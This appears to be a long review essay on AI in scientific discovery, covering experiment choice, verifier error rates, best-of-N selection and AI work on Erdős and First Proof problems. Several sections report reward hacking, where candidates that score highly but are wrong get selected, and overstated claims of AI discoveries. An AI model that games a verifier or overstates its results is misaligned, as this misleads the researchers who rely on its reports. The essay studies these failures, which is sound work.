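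In one room, a force drove a red ball north, and pushing or throwing any object briefly switched the force off. Astra noticed the ball start moving again, postponed its planned experiment, measured the delay and worked out the law. Gemini 3.7 Flash observed a similar restart but continued with its original plan.

The zeros partly reflect a strict standard. Claude Opus 5 identified the correct law in 16.7% of its runs, but none of its reports passed the check on evidence. Astra's reports nearly always passed that check, but only 19.0% of them gave the correct law. Allowing Astra 500 turns did not help, because it stopped after about 40. Its discoveries rose from 7 in 42 runs to 12 (28.6%) when it was told that the laws might be different and given a clue about each room. The theory predicts some improvement, because a clue is information from someone who already knows the answer. Discoveries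 fell from 7 to 2 (4.8%) when Astra could not build instruments. With so few runs, chance could explain either difference.

In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) explicitly asked eleven models, all older than Astra, to work out the laws of 22 simulated worlds by placing particles and watching them move. To separate how well the models chose experiments from how well they interpreted results, the researchers also ran a version in which a program placed the particles at random. The open-source models did about as well with random experiments as with their own, so they gained little from choosing. The researchers also cite an analysis of reasoning in eight scientific fields, in which models ignored evidence in 68% of cases.

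An earlier experiment, *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (2025), replaced real feedback with random feedback and concluded that the models of the time did not use experimental results to choose their next experiment. Training seems to correct this weakness at least partly. In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), Kriz, Berthon and colleagues rewarded a model for the expected information gain of its questions in Twenty Questions. The model got better at the game, including on categories it had not trained on, and at a test in which a model questions a patient.

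### Neptune, Vulcan and the missing hypothesis

All these methods assume that the true hypothesis is on the list. If none of the 1,024 hypotheses is true, ten halving tests will still leave a false one that has passed every test, because each test eliminates only half of those that remain. Rainforth and colleagues likewise warn that the method depends on how well the researcher's model matches the process that produces the data.

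Le Verrier ran into both situations, first with Neptune and then with Vulcan. An unseen planet could explain the path of Uranus, but some astronomers suspected that Newton's law of gravity might not hold exactly at such distances. Johann Galle then looked for the planet from the Berlin observatory and found it on the first night, within a degree of the predicted position.

In Mercury's case, the point where the orbit comes closest to the Sun was advancing faster than predicted. In 1859, Le Verrier put the excess at 38 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree) a century, which later astronomers corrected to 43. His reasoning was about as good as it had been for Neptune, and that success was a sensible reason to trust it. An amateur astronomer reported seeing Vulcan cross the Sun, and Le Verrier believed him, but decades of searching never confirmed the sighting.

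Mercury's orbit alone could not have settled the matter, because several theories fit the same data, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall noted that Mercury's extra motion would also follow if gravity weakened with distance to the power of 2.00000016 instead of exactly 2. By 1915 there was a third explanation, general relativity. All three can produce the figure of 43 arcseconds, so thinking harder about that figure can't rule any of them out.

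To decide between the theories, astronomers needed cases where their predictions differed. Hall's change would also turn the Moon's orbit by about an extra 140 arcseconds a century, and careful calculations of the Moon's motion ruled that out. Those calculations relied on existing observations, so astronomers could reject Hall's change by reasoning, without a new experiment. But they had to search the sky to find out whether Vulcan existed.

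General relativity had one advantage over both rivals even before anyone tested a new prediction, because it gave Mercury's 43 arcseconds with nothing left to adjust. Astronomers could adjust Vulcan's mass and orbit, or Hall's exponent, to match Mercury. But general relativity had not been developed by 1859. With the theories then available, another planet was probably the best guess, and a better calculation would only have given a more precise orbit for a planet that does not exist.

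In Wiemann and colleagues' experiment, even the strongest of the models passed only about half the worlds, and consistently failed those that required inferring something hidden, such as invisible particles or an extra dimension. A formula can fit the observed motion well without including its cause, and the model with the most accurate predictions did not have the best explanations.

### How little evidence might be enough?

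Yudkowsky makes the strongest case that a much better reasoner would have included the right theory on the list. He accepts the information bound, but thinks people greatly underestimate how much a little evidence can establish.

*Einstein's Arrogance* (2007) starts with a story about the 1919 eclipse expeditions, which tested whether the Sun bends starlight as general relativity predicts. When asked what he would do if the observations went against him, Einstein replied that he would feel sorry for God, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky defends this confidence by calculating how much evidence it takes to find a correct theory. Picking one hypothesis out of 100 million takes about 27 bits of evidence, since 2^27 is about 134 million. With a weaker test, which one in a million wrong hypotheses passes, about a hundred wrong ones would remain. So if Einstein's equations were right, he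 must already have had enough evidence to pick them out of many alternatives. Yudkowsky argues that it would be a strange coincidence if Einstein had just enough evidence to find the theory but not enough to be confident in it.

The economist Robin Hanson objected in a comment that most theorists who think they have the right theory are wrong, so Einstein may just have been lucky. Einstein's history gives this some support. He had worked out an earlier version of his theory in detail, and it was wrong. When he and his friend Michele Besso used that version in 1913 to calculate Mercury's extra motion, they got 18 arcseconds. But the observation that counted against it was more than fifty years old, which fits Yudkowsky's view that much of the necessary evidence was already available.

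*That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Yudkowsky, goes further. In it, the average person is far more intelligent than today, and flickering stars send a message at one bit per second. The message turns out to be a series of pictures from another universe. From the first few, people work out the geometry of that universe and much of its physics. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though perhaps not as the most likely one.

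The information bound does not rule this out. One uncompressed colour image of 640 by 480 pixels contains more than seven million bits, and Yudkowsky's argument requires only a few dozen of them to bear on the laws of physics. He acknowledges that repeated information doesn't count twice, and that a bit provides no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. The disagreement is about how many of the seven million bits are useful. Even in the story, a false theory remains one of the two leading explanations for ten years, until the second picture refutes it. The third picture then forces a major revision of the surviving theory.

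The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that the relevant effects are too small to appear in the pictures. Two apples that fall side by side do not visibly move towards each other, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. By Newton's law, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move about a billionth of a metre towards the other in ten seconds. (titotal's own figure is about ten times smaller, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) A gentle breeze would move them far more. Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball and a delicate balance shielded from air currents to measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory.

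titotal also argues that the frames fit many theories. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Both are simpler than an unseen body the size of the Earth. titotal then reveals that the pictures of an apple and of grass in the post came from computer graphics, whose makers had programmed in neither Newton's law of gravity nor general relativity.

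One commenter answered that general relativity and Newton's law predict nearly the same motion for everyday objects, so the frames aren't evidence for Newton's law over general relativity. On this view, the choice depends on which theory is simpler, and a good enough mathematician might find general relativity quite simple. The point is reasonable for those two theories but doesn't address the spaceship.

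Yudkowsky's claim therefore holds only if the pictures contain a detectable trace of the law and simplicity is a good guide to which of the remaining theories is true. titotal's reply applies only if the reasoner has just the pictures, and titotal concedes that no real system would be so restricted. An AI system with access to scientific papers starts with the results of centuries of experiments, which may already contain the answers to some questions.

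### Answers that are too hard to compute

Yudkowsky's argument also depends on having enough computing power. His theoretical limit is Solomonoff induction, a procedure that considers every hypothesis a computer could express, gives more weight to simpler ones, and updates all of them on the evidence. He says this assumes infinite computing power.

Even someone who knows the laws of nature exactly may not have enough computing power to work out what follows from them. The behaviour of electrons in a solid, for example, follows from the Schrödinger equation. The smallest unit of table salt, one sodium and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons. On a coarse grid with ten points in each direction, recording the state of one electron takes 1,000 numbers, and recording the joint state of all 28 takes 1,000^28, or 10^84, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

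Physicists use approximations instead. They want to predict properties such as the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have, which determines such things as the colour of an LED. Approximations that are quick to compute can get it wrong by a factor of two. Better ones take much longer, and if the computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of electrons, a system with ten times as many electrons takes 10,000 times as long. A superior reasoner might find better approximations, and quantum computers may help. Nobody has shown how accurate a practical method could become, so this objection is strong against today's methods but may not hold for future ones.

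Chaos sets a firmer limit, because small uncertainties in a chaotic system grow exponentially. Heninger (2023) gives the example of a pinball, whose position becomes about five times more uncertain each time it hits a disk. An uncertainty the size of an atom therefore grows to the size of a disk after 12 bounces. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four bounces. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that no amount of intelligence removes this limit, because measurements are never perfectly precise. They add that people can often still predict a chaotic system's statistics, such as its average behaviour, when they can't predict its exact path.

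Critics mostly accept the physics but doubt that it matters much. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *superintelligence is not omniscience* suggests asking a superintelligence for plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that limits on prediction would not stop such a system from outsmarting people. Heninger and Johnson's argument therefore applies only to discoveries that depend on details nobody can measure well enough.

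Engineers can often avoid such details by choosing a design whose behaviour is easy to predict. Researchers who want to know whether ripasudil helps people with dry AMD see can't switch to an easier question. If everything they now know would be about equally likely whether or not the drug works, better reasoning won't give them the answer, and they will have to test the drug in patients.

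## What happens when the checks make mistakes

Nearly every check in science can give the wrong answer, including tests in patients. Proof checkers for mathematics come closest to being an exception. With any other verifier, submitting more candidates lets more wrong ones through, so it may not lead to more discoveries.

### The share of accepted candidates that are correct

Let b be the base rate, t the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts, and f its false positive rate. Out of all the candidates submitted, a fraction bt are correct and pass, and a fraction (1 − b)f are wrong and pass. Therefore

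share of accepted candidates that are correct = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

The share of accepted candidates that are correct follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from new evidence. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct candidates and 5% of wrong ones. If the base rate is 1%, meaning that 1% of all candidates are correct, the share is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15%. With the same verifier and a base rate of 30%, it is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.035), or about 89%.

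The same rule is easier to use with odds. An acceptance multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by t/f, which here is 18, so odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99. Halving the false positive rate doubles the multiplier to 36, while accepting every correct candidate only raises it to 20. Passing a second check with the same error rates multiplies the odds by 18 again, which raises the share of accepted candidates that are correct from 15% to 77%, but only if the second check's mistakes are independent of the first's.

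If every attempt goes to the verifier, the base rate is the success rate p. Better reasoning therefore makes each acceptance more trustworthy, as well as reducing the number of attempts needed. The gain in trustworthiness disappears if the model's remaining mistakes are so much harder to spot that f rises by a larger factor than the odds of being correct. With this verifier, that can't happen when p goes from 1% to 30%. Even if it accepted every wrong candidate, 28% of the accepted ones would be correct, compared with 15% when p was 1%. But when p goes from 1% to 2%, the odds only double, and a rise in f from 5% to 11% would make the accepted candidates slightly less trustworthy.

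### Are a better model's mistakes harder to spot?

In programming, models that solve more problems also tend to have higher false positive rates. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, each with a few tests, and HumanEval+ adds many more tests to the same problems. A program that passes the original tests but fails the added ones is a false positive. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared 17 models this way. The false positive rate ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early and weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o, and the models ranked in almost the same order by false positive rate as by success rate. Ten models tested on another set of programming problems showed the same pattern.

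A likely reason is that a strong model's wrong programs are nearly right. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes ten wrong programs that had passed the original tests. One was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers, which the original tests missed because they contained only whole numbers. Others failed on an empty list or took too long on large inputs.

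Stroebl and colleagues also found that accepted programs from stronger models were more often correct. This is compatible with stronger models' higher false positive rates because they write far fewer wrong programs. Suppose the weak model solves 10% of problems and the strong one 90%, and the tests accept every correct program. With false positive rates of 1.5% and 31%, about 88% of the weak model's accepted programs are correct, against 97% of the strong model's. The strong model's false positive rate is 20 times as high, but its odds of writing a correct program are 81 times as high, so a larger share of its accepted programs are correct.

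The problem may be easier to fix for verifiers that give a score instead of a pass or a fail. Iyengar tested 19 reward models, models trained to score answers, on 500 competition mathematics problems. With a fixed passing score, 16 of the 19 accepted wrong answers from a model with 70 billion parameters more often than wrong answers from a smaller model in the same family with 8 billion. When Iyengar reset the passing score so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often, which is what chance would produce. But resetting the score requires answers already known to be right or wrong, and there are few of these for open research questions.

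The proviso therefore fails in part, at least for fixed tests. Better reasoning still made accepted results more trustworthy in these experiments because success rates rose so much. On very hard problems, a better model may raise p only from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, and a 20-fold rise in the false positive rate would outweigh that tenfold improvement.

### Picking one candidate out of many

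Now suppose that a model makes N attempts at one problem, the verifier checks them all, and the user picks one of the accepted candidates at random. Each attempt is accepted with probability s = pt + (1 − p)f, so the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − s)^N. Whichever one the user picks is correct with probability pt/s, by Bayes' rule. The chance of ending up with a correct answer is the product:

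(pt/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

More attempts bring the second factor closer to 1, but they don't affect the first. With p = 0.01 and the verifier from the earlier example, the results are:

| Attempts | Chance that at least one is correct | Chance that the picked one is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 14.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 15.3% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 15.4% |

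After about 50 attempts, nearly all extra computing is wasted. With a proof checker, f is close to zero and the limit is close to 100%, so repeated attempts are much more useful in formal mathematics than in most other fields.

Results also level off in practice. Iyengar sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 128 mathematics problems. At least one answer was correct for 98% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct for only about 43%.

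The paper by Stroebl and colleagues, first titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*, was an early warning about this limit. It compared a single attempt by GPT-4o with weaker models that could keep trying until a program passed the original tests. Several of the weaker models could not match GPT-4o however many attempts they were allowed, because even their programs that passed the tests were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts.

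They also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program that passes does harm. If a correct program counts as +1 and an accepted wrong one as −4, an accepted program is worth using only when it has more than an 80% chance of being correct. With those values, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even with no penalty for computing. Models solve the easy problems within a few attempts, so later acceptances come increasingly from hard problems, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. When the harm from a mistake was large enough, the best number of attempts was zero. The models are old now, and for some of them more attempts were best when mistakes did little harm.

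Results can also get worse with more attempts even when wrong answers carry no extra penalty, if the user always picks the candidate with the highest score. Suppose a fifth of candidates are correct and score 8 out of 10, one in a hundred is wrong but scores 10, and the rest are wrong and score 5. With N attempts, the highest-scoring candidate is correct with probability 0.99^N − 0.79^N. That is 20% for one attempt and 83% for fourteen, but it falls to 37% for a hundred, because by then one of the rare misleading candidates has probably appeared. Researchers call this reward hacking, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the rise and fall as a common pattern.

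More attempts don't always make results worse. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that the outcome depends on whether correct or wrong candidates dominate the very highest scores. If the scores of both kinds follow bell curves, results can eventually get worse with more attempts when the wrong candidates' scores are more widely spread, even if their average is lower.

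*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model proposes several actions and a simulated robot carries out the one that a verifier scores highest. With faulty verifiers, choosing among more actions made results worse in some tasks but improved them on average. In one group of tasks, the robot completed 82% safely when a faulty verifier chose among 30 actions, but only 70% when it chose among 75. That group was selected because it showed the effect strongly. Over all 60 cases, going from 1 action to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% with faulty verifiers and to 49.8% with a perfect one, so the verifiers' errors removed about half of the possible gain.

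Rejecting correct candidates matters most when there are few attempts. On a set of real software problems, Iyengar found that a coding system solved 32.5% of them with one attempt at each. Filtering those attempts with an LLM lowered the figure to 25.1%, because the filter rejected some correct solutions and there were no other attempts to use instead.

### Testing a hundred false hypotheses

The same arithmetic applies when scientists test many hypotheses on data. In a test at the 5% level, a false hypothesis has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If 100 false hypotheses go through independent tests, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%, and on average five pass. An AI system that runs 100 analyses in an afternoon and reports the most striking one will therefore nearly always report a positive result, even if there is no real effect.

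The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Testing each of the 100 hypotheses at the 0.05% level keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%. But stricter tests miss more real effects. If a common type of test (two-sided, with normally distributed errors) detects a real effect 90% of the time at the 5% level, it detects the same effect only about 41% of the time at the 0.05% level. If one hypothesis in 100 is true, the stricter level raises the share of accepted hypotheses that are true from 15% to 89%, but the test misses more than half of the true ones. Restoring the 90% detection rate takes about 2.2 times as much data for every hypothesis.

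It often takes less work to retest only the hypotheses that pass. If one in 100 is true, about six in 100 pass the first test on average, and researchers can test those again on new data at the 5% level. A true hypothesis passes both tests 81% of the time, and 77% of the hypotheses that pass both are true. The second test must use new data because reanalyzing the old data can repeat the same chance result.

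To judge a statistical result, readers also need to know how many hypotheses the researchers tried. A result at the 5% level is much weaker evidence if it was the best of 100 tests than if it was the only one. Readers don't need this count for a mathematical proof that a reliable checker has accepted, because earlier failed attempts don't affect whether the proof is valid.

### Accepted errors in later work

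So far, a false positive affects only one result, but it can do more damage if later work builds on it. NOVA, the mathematical model of AI systems that retrain on whatever passes their checks, describes how this could happen.

Let M be the probability that a candidate is both correct and new, U the probability that it is wrong, and t and f the verifier's rates as before. The remaining candidates are correct results that the system already has. If the system wants at most a share w of its newly accepted results to be wrong, then approximately

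f ≤ tMw / (U(1 − w))

Suppose t = 0.9, half of all candidates are wrong, and at most 10% of the accepted new results may be wrong. If 30% of candidates are new and correct, a false positive rate of 6% is low enough. Once the easy discoveries have run out and only 1% are new and correct, the rate must be below 0.2%. A verifier that was adequate at first can become inadequate just because the model repeats itself more often, even if its reasoning is no worse. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap.

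Retraining can then make an accepted error more common. In the model, each round of training raises the probability of candidates that resemble the accepted ones. If an accepted error gets twice the boost of a correct candidate that nobody has found yet, the correct candidate's probability relative to the error's halves each round. After ten rounds, that ratio has fallen by a factor of about a thousand, and there is a positive probability that the system never produces the correct candidate, however long it runs. Pulling the system partly back towards a fixed starting point after each round limits this drift but doesn't remove the errors it has already accepted.

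NOVA treats discoveries as separate items that a system draws at random. Its stated limitations include leaving out how neural networks learn, correlated errors, and advances that consist of a new way of looking at a problem. It does not show how quickly contamination would build up in a real system.

Some experimental evidence suggests that errors feed back in this way. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports training on medical and science questions, with another model checking each answer against a list of criteria. One checking model agreed with a panel of reference models on 76% to 82% of judgements, and a better one on 92%. Training with the worse checker stopped improving the model after step 200, while training with the better one was still improving it at the end. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) suggests treating it as a warning sign if, during such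 training, the verifier accepts more answers while fewer are correct. Detecting this requires checking a sample of the answers by a more reliable method.

### A test in which stricter checks did not help

Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality*, tested whether stronger verifiers lead to better discoveries and found no such effect. They pre-registered the test, fixing the hypothesis and the analysis before collecting the main data.

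The researchers used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. It proposed rules for two practical problems, scheduling factory orders and deciding which computing tasks cars should hand over to roadside equipment. The researchers ran 100 paired sessions for each problem. In each session, the model proposed 20 rules, and a program generated 20 random ones for comparison. Three verifiers of increasing strictness then filtered the same rules. From those that passed, the researchers took the rule that scored best on a training example and scored it once on a new example.

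The model's lead over the random rules did not clearly grow with stricter verifiers, as it should have if strictness helped. In scheduling, the lead was 0.28 with the two more lenient verifiers and 0.38 with the strictest, a difference that could easily be chance. In the car problem, the lead shrank from 0.10 to 0.06, a statistically significant drop. The strictest verifier sometimes rejected good rules. In one session, it rejected a rule that would have scored 0.52 on the new example, and the replacement scored 0.

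The result is less surprising because the verifiers differed so little. The two more lenient verifiers led to the same chosen rule in all 100 scheduling sessions and 99 of 100 car sessions. Chen and colleagues had also tested the verifiers on a separate set of random and deliberately altered rules. In the car problem, the three verifiers rejected 34.8%, 35.5% and 36.1% of these rules, and in scheduling even the strictest rejected only 10.9%. The final choice depended mainly on the training score, which stayed the same throughout.

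A later, unplanned analysis found that adding the random rules to the model's own would have improved scheduling results, but not results in the car problem. Another found that the strictest verifier did help in the car problem when the equipment was busier and the constraints mattered more. These analyses can only suggest hypotheses, and Chen and colleagues plan further pre-registered experiments to test some of them.

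The experiment shows that adding checks won't help if they rarely catch the mistakes a model makes, or if they reject good candidates along with bad ones. It provides little evidence about larger models or about fields where a candidate is either true or false. It also leaves out the feedback used in the medical and science training, where a better verifier changed what the model learned to write.

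### When models judge better than they produce

Developers increasingly use LLMs as verifiers, but judging a whole answer is often not much easier than producing one. Iyengar analysed eight LLM judges on answers to the 500 competition problems. A randomly chosen judge accepted 93.1% of the correct answers but also 50.7% of the wrong ones, so its acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by only 1.8. Taking the majority verdict of nine calls raised these rates to 95.5% and 53.4%, which left the multiplier at about 1.8. Voting can't correct mistakes that most judges share, and a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

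Voting did help on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where voting over nine calls accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single call and somewhat more correct ones. With 64 candidate answers per question, this raised the share of questions answered correctly by 4.8 percentage points. In general, voting makes an accepted answer more likely to be correct only when it multiplies the acceptance rate of correct answers by a larger factor than that of wrong answers.

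Models judge more accurately when the question is narrower. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b judge whether whole solutions to research-level mathematics problems were valid, and whether particular suspected errors in such solutions were real and serious. The model ranked a bad item as worse than an acceptable one 68% of the time for whole solutions and 90% of the time for suspected errors, compared with 50% for guessing. The answer key for the suspected errors came from a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, so the 90% figure is only as reliable as that model's judgement.

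A model can judge work it could not have produced if checking the work is a smaller task than producing it, such as confirming that one step is faulty, repeating a calculation or running a program. It loses this advantage when judging the work requires the same knowledge as producing it. For example, a model that treats a false theorem as true will use it in its own proofs and accept it in someone else's.

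### Sparing experts without losing discoveries

The same paper uses this difference to reduce the work of human reviewers, who are scarce and, in many fields, overloaded. When correct candidates are rare, rejecting one is worse than having a reviewer read several wrong ones. The paper therefore limits the share of correct candidates that the verifier may reject, for example to 5%, and within that limit has it reject as many wrong ones as possible.

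The number of candidates that experts must read for each correct one they receive is the inverse of the share from Bayes' rule:

reviews per correct candidate = 1 + (1 − b)f / (bt)

The paper's method, OSVerify, splits a solution into parts and asks a model to list possible errors in each part and in the whole. It then makes further calls to examine each suspected error 16 times, labeling it unreal, minor or serious each time. The solution's score is the largest share of "serious" labels for any single error, and OSVerify rejects the solution if the score reaches a chosen threshold.

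One test used solutions to problems from the Putnam competition, a university mathematics contest, and allowed each method to reject at most 5% of the correct solutions. Taking 16 ordinary votes on each whole solution rejected 38.4% of the wrong ones, while OSVerify rejected 70.4%. If those rates held for a stream of candidates of which 1% were correct, experts would have to read about 65 candidates per correct one with voting and 32 with OSVerify, compared with 100 without filtering. Over three sets of problems, OSVerify reduced the number of wrong solutions left for experts by 46% on average. Training the model that examines the errors increased this reduction to 57%. Increasing the number of ordinary votes from 16 to 64 hardly changed the results.

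The test sets were small. The Putnam set had 50 correct solutions, so a 5% limit allowed the method to reject two of them, and the research-level set had 35. In the main comparison, the researchers also chose the thresholds on the same solutions they used to measure performance, which makes any method look better than it would in practice. They repeated the Putnam test with thresholds from a separate set of correct solutions. OSVerify then rejected 2 of the 50 correct solutions and 45 of the 58 wrong ones, while voting rejected no solutions at all.

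The researchers also ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 OpenAI preprints that each claimed to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. It found mistakes in all 11. OpenAI's own models had missed these mistakes, and human experts later confirmed them. The main conclusions still held after revision, so they count as correct candidates in Bayes' rule. A verifier that rejected every paper containing a mistake would have rejected all of them.

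## AI attempts on open mathematical problems

In October 2025, OpenAI's vice president for science, Kevin Weil, announced in a post that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős, but the model had found answers already on the internet. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, called the claim misleading. Weil's post has since disappeared.

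The definition of "open" on Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems made the mistake easier to make. It roughly means that at least one professional mathematician looked online for a published solution and didn't find one, according to *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5 had done a useful literature search but had not solved an open problem. To judge a claim like Weil's, a reader needs to know how many problems the model tried, how many candidate solutions it produced, how many of those were correct, and how many were new, but few announcements give all four numbers.

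### Aletheia's 700 problems

From 2 to 9 December 2025, Feng and colleagues, a team from Google DeepMind and several universities, ran a research agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. (An agent is a model that software runs for many steps, usually with access to tools.) Aletheia uses Google's Gemini Deep Think model and includes a verifier that checks proofs written in ordinary language. Mathematicians graded the proofs that the verifier accepted.

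| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Open problems tried | 700 |
| Candidates that the verifier accepted | 212 |
| Candidates that people could clearly grade | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new | 4 |

The other 137 graded candidates were fundamentally flawed. If Aletheia produced at most one candidate per problem, no more than 637 candidates were wrong, so the verifier's false positive rate was at least 21%. The team did not grade the candidates the verifier rejected because there were too many to read, so the number of correct ones among them is unknown.

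Fifty candidates were logically sound but answered a question Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one. Aletheia did not have the definitions that Bloom's site uses, and some of the problem statements contained mistakes. In one case the mistake was in Erdős's own paper, and the site had copied it accurately. A proof checker would have accepted Aletheia's answer because the reasoning was sound.

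Of the 13 answers to the intended question, five were solutions that Aletheia had found in the literature. Another four were its own, but people later found earlier solutions to those problems. That left four with no known earlier solution, down from a peak of nine. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) still cites an older count of five. The count fell only because people found earlier work, not because of errors in the mathematics. For example, problem 397 was a variant of a question from a 2012 selection test for the Chinese olympiad team, and a passing remark in a 1981 paper had already answered problem 1089. Feng and colleagues found searching the literature harder than checking the proofs. They also warn that a model may reproduce a solution it absorbed in training without anyone noticing, which they call "subconscious plagiarism".

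None of the four new answers would make a research paper by itself. The most interesting one was on problem 1051, but five mathematicians could not agree on whether its original proof was complete. Four accepted it, while the fifth thought that one step, which Aletheia had labeled standard, needed an argument. The team therefore published a different attempt at the same problem.

Aletheia therefore gave a correct answer to the intended question for 1.9% of the problems and an apparently new one for 0.6%. Feng and colleagues emphasised the full counts on the advice of Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles. They say that people who claim AI is accelerating science tend to list the cases where a model was faster than a person and leave out the hours people spend checking wrong answers, repairing subtle errors and looking for earlier work. Tao also keeps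 a public wiki of AI contributions to Erdős problems. *From Solvers to Research* calls it an observational register, so dividing its successes by its entries would not give a success rate.

The first Erdős problem that an AI system solved on its own, with no earlier solution known, was probably number 728, in January 2026. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), Tao vouched that no human observation had supplied the argument. However, the problem's original wording was vague, and people had to work out what Erdős intended. Kevin Barreto, who was partly responsible for the result, stresses that the proof closely follows earlier human arguments.

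### First Proof

Testing AI on problems with unpublished solutions avoids most of this trouble. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas (smaller theorems used to prove a larger result) from their current research, under the name First Proof. They had already proved all ten and gave everyone else about a week to prove them.

In the organisers' own tests, models wrote a confident proof for every problem, but only two of the ten were correct, so the models' confidence didn't help in choosing which proofs to read. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that a proof nearly identical to one of the correct ones already existed. A proof sketch for another problem had also been online, but the models failed to fill in its gaps. Experts soon found holes in proofs submitted by outsiders too.

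OpenAI did better, though with more help, when it gave the problems to an internal model still in training. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the model first solved two problems, and at least three more as training continued. The company initially thought six of its proofs were probably right, then withdrew one after experts examined it. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to clarify proofs after expert feedback, and for some problems picked the best of a few attempts. OpenAI acknowledged that this was not a properly controlled evaluation.

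Making several attempts at each problem and picking the best can greatly increase the number solved. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, making three independent attempts at each problem instead of one raises the average number solved from two in ten to nearly five in ten, provided an expert can recognise a correct proof.

Estimates of how many first-round problems AI solved therefore depend heavily on who was counting and what they allowed. The organisers' tests found two solutions, OpenAI claimed at least five, and a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's proofs, according to Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, later estimated without formal grading that all the systems together had solved about six to eight.

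The second round was better controlled. In June, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade the work of four AI systems on ten new problems. Johnson (2026), in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, reports that seven problems received at least one correct solution. Some solutions were flawless, others needed small revisions, and some failed completely. Seven is the combined total for all four systems, not one model's success rate, and it could have been reached without any system solving more than two problems. The result is still strong evidence of ability, because the answers were secret and people outside the AI companies did the grading. Grading was also hard work, and the Fields medallist Martin Hairer said that it took "quite a lot of effort to convince yourself it's right".

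### The unit-distance disproof and the ten results

By then, OpenAI had a result that mathematicians cared about for its own sake. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that, among n points in a plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n, and more slowly than n^(1 + c) for every fixed c above zero. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this with a construction from algebraic number theory, which extends the arithmetic of whole numbers to larger number systems. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told Johnson that the model was general, not tuned for mathematics, and had worked without human input.

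Nine mathematicians checked the argument and wrote an explanation of it, and Liu reports that many consider it worthy of a top journal because the method is so new. Others have since used the method. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five later papers, including one that disproves another well-known conjecture, the sum-product conjecture, for real numbers. The original result is a discovery in the strict sense, but OpenAI found it while evaluating a model on open research problems, and the announcement doesn't give the number of problems the model failed to solve.

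Anthropic had a comparable success in July, when its employee Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture is that a polynomial map that stretches volume by the same factor everywhere never sends two points to the same place. Alpöge announced an explicit map of this kind that does send two points to the same place, and others verified it by computer within a day. Liu notes that experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which is still open.

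On 1 August OpenAI released what it called a selection of ten results from an internal version of Astra. They included better limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space, and the first known non-sofic group, an algebraic object that simpler groups cannot approximate in a certain way. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model formalised each argument in Lean. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find the ten solutions would cost about $2,000, or $200 each.

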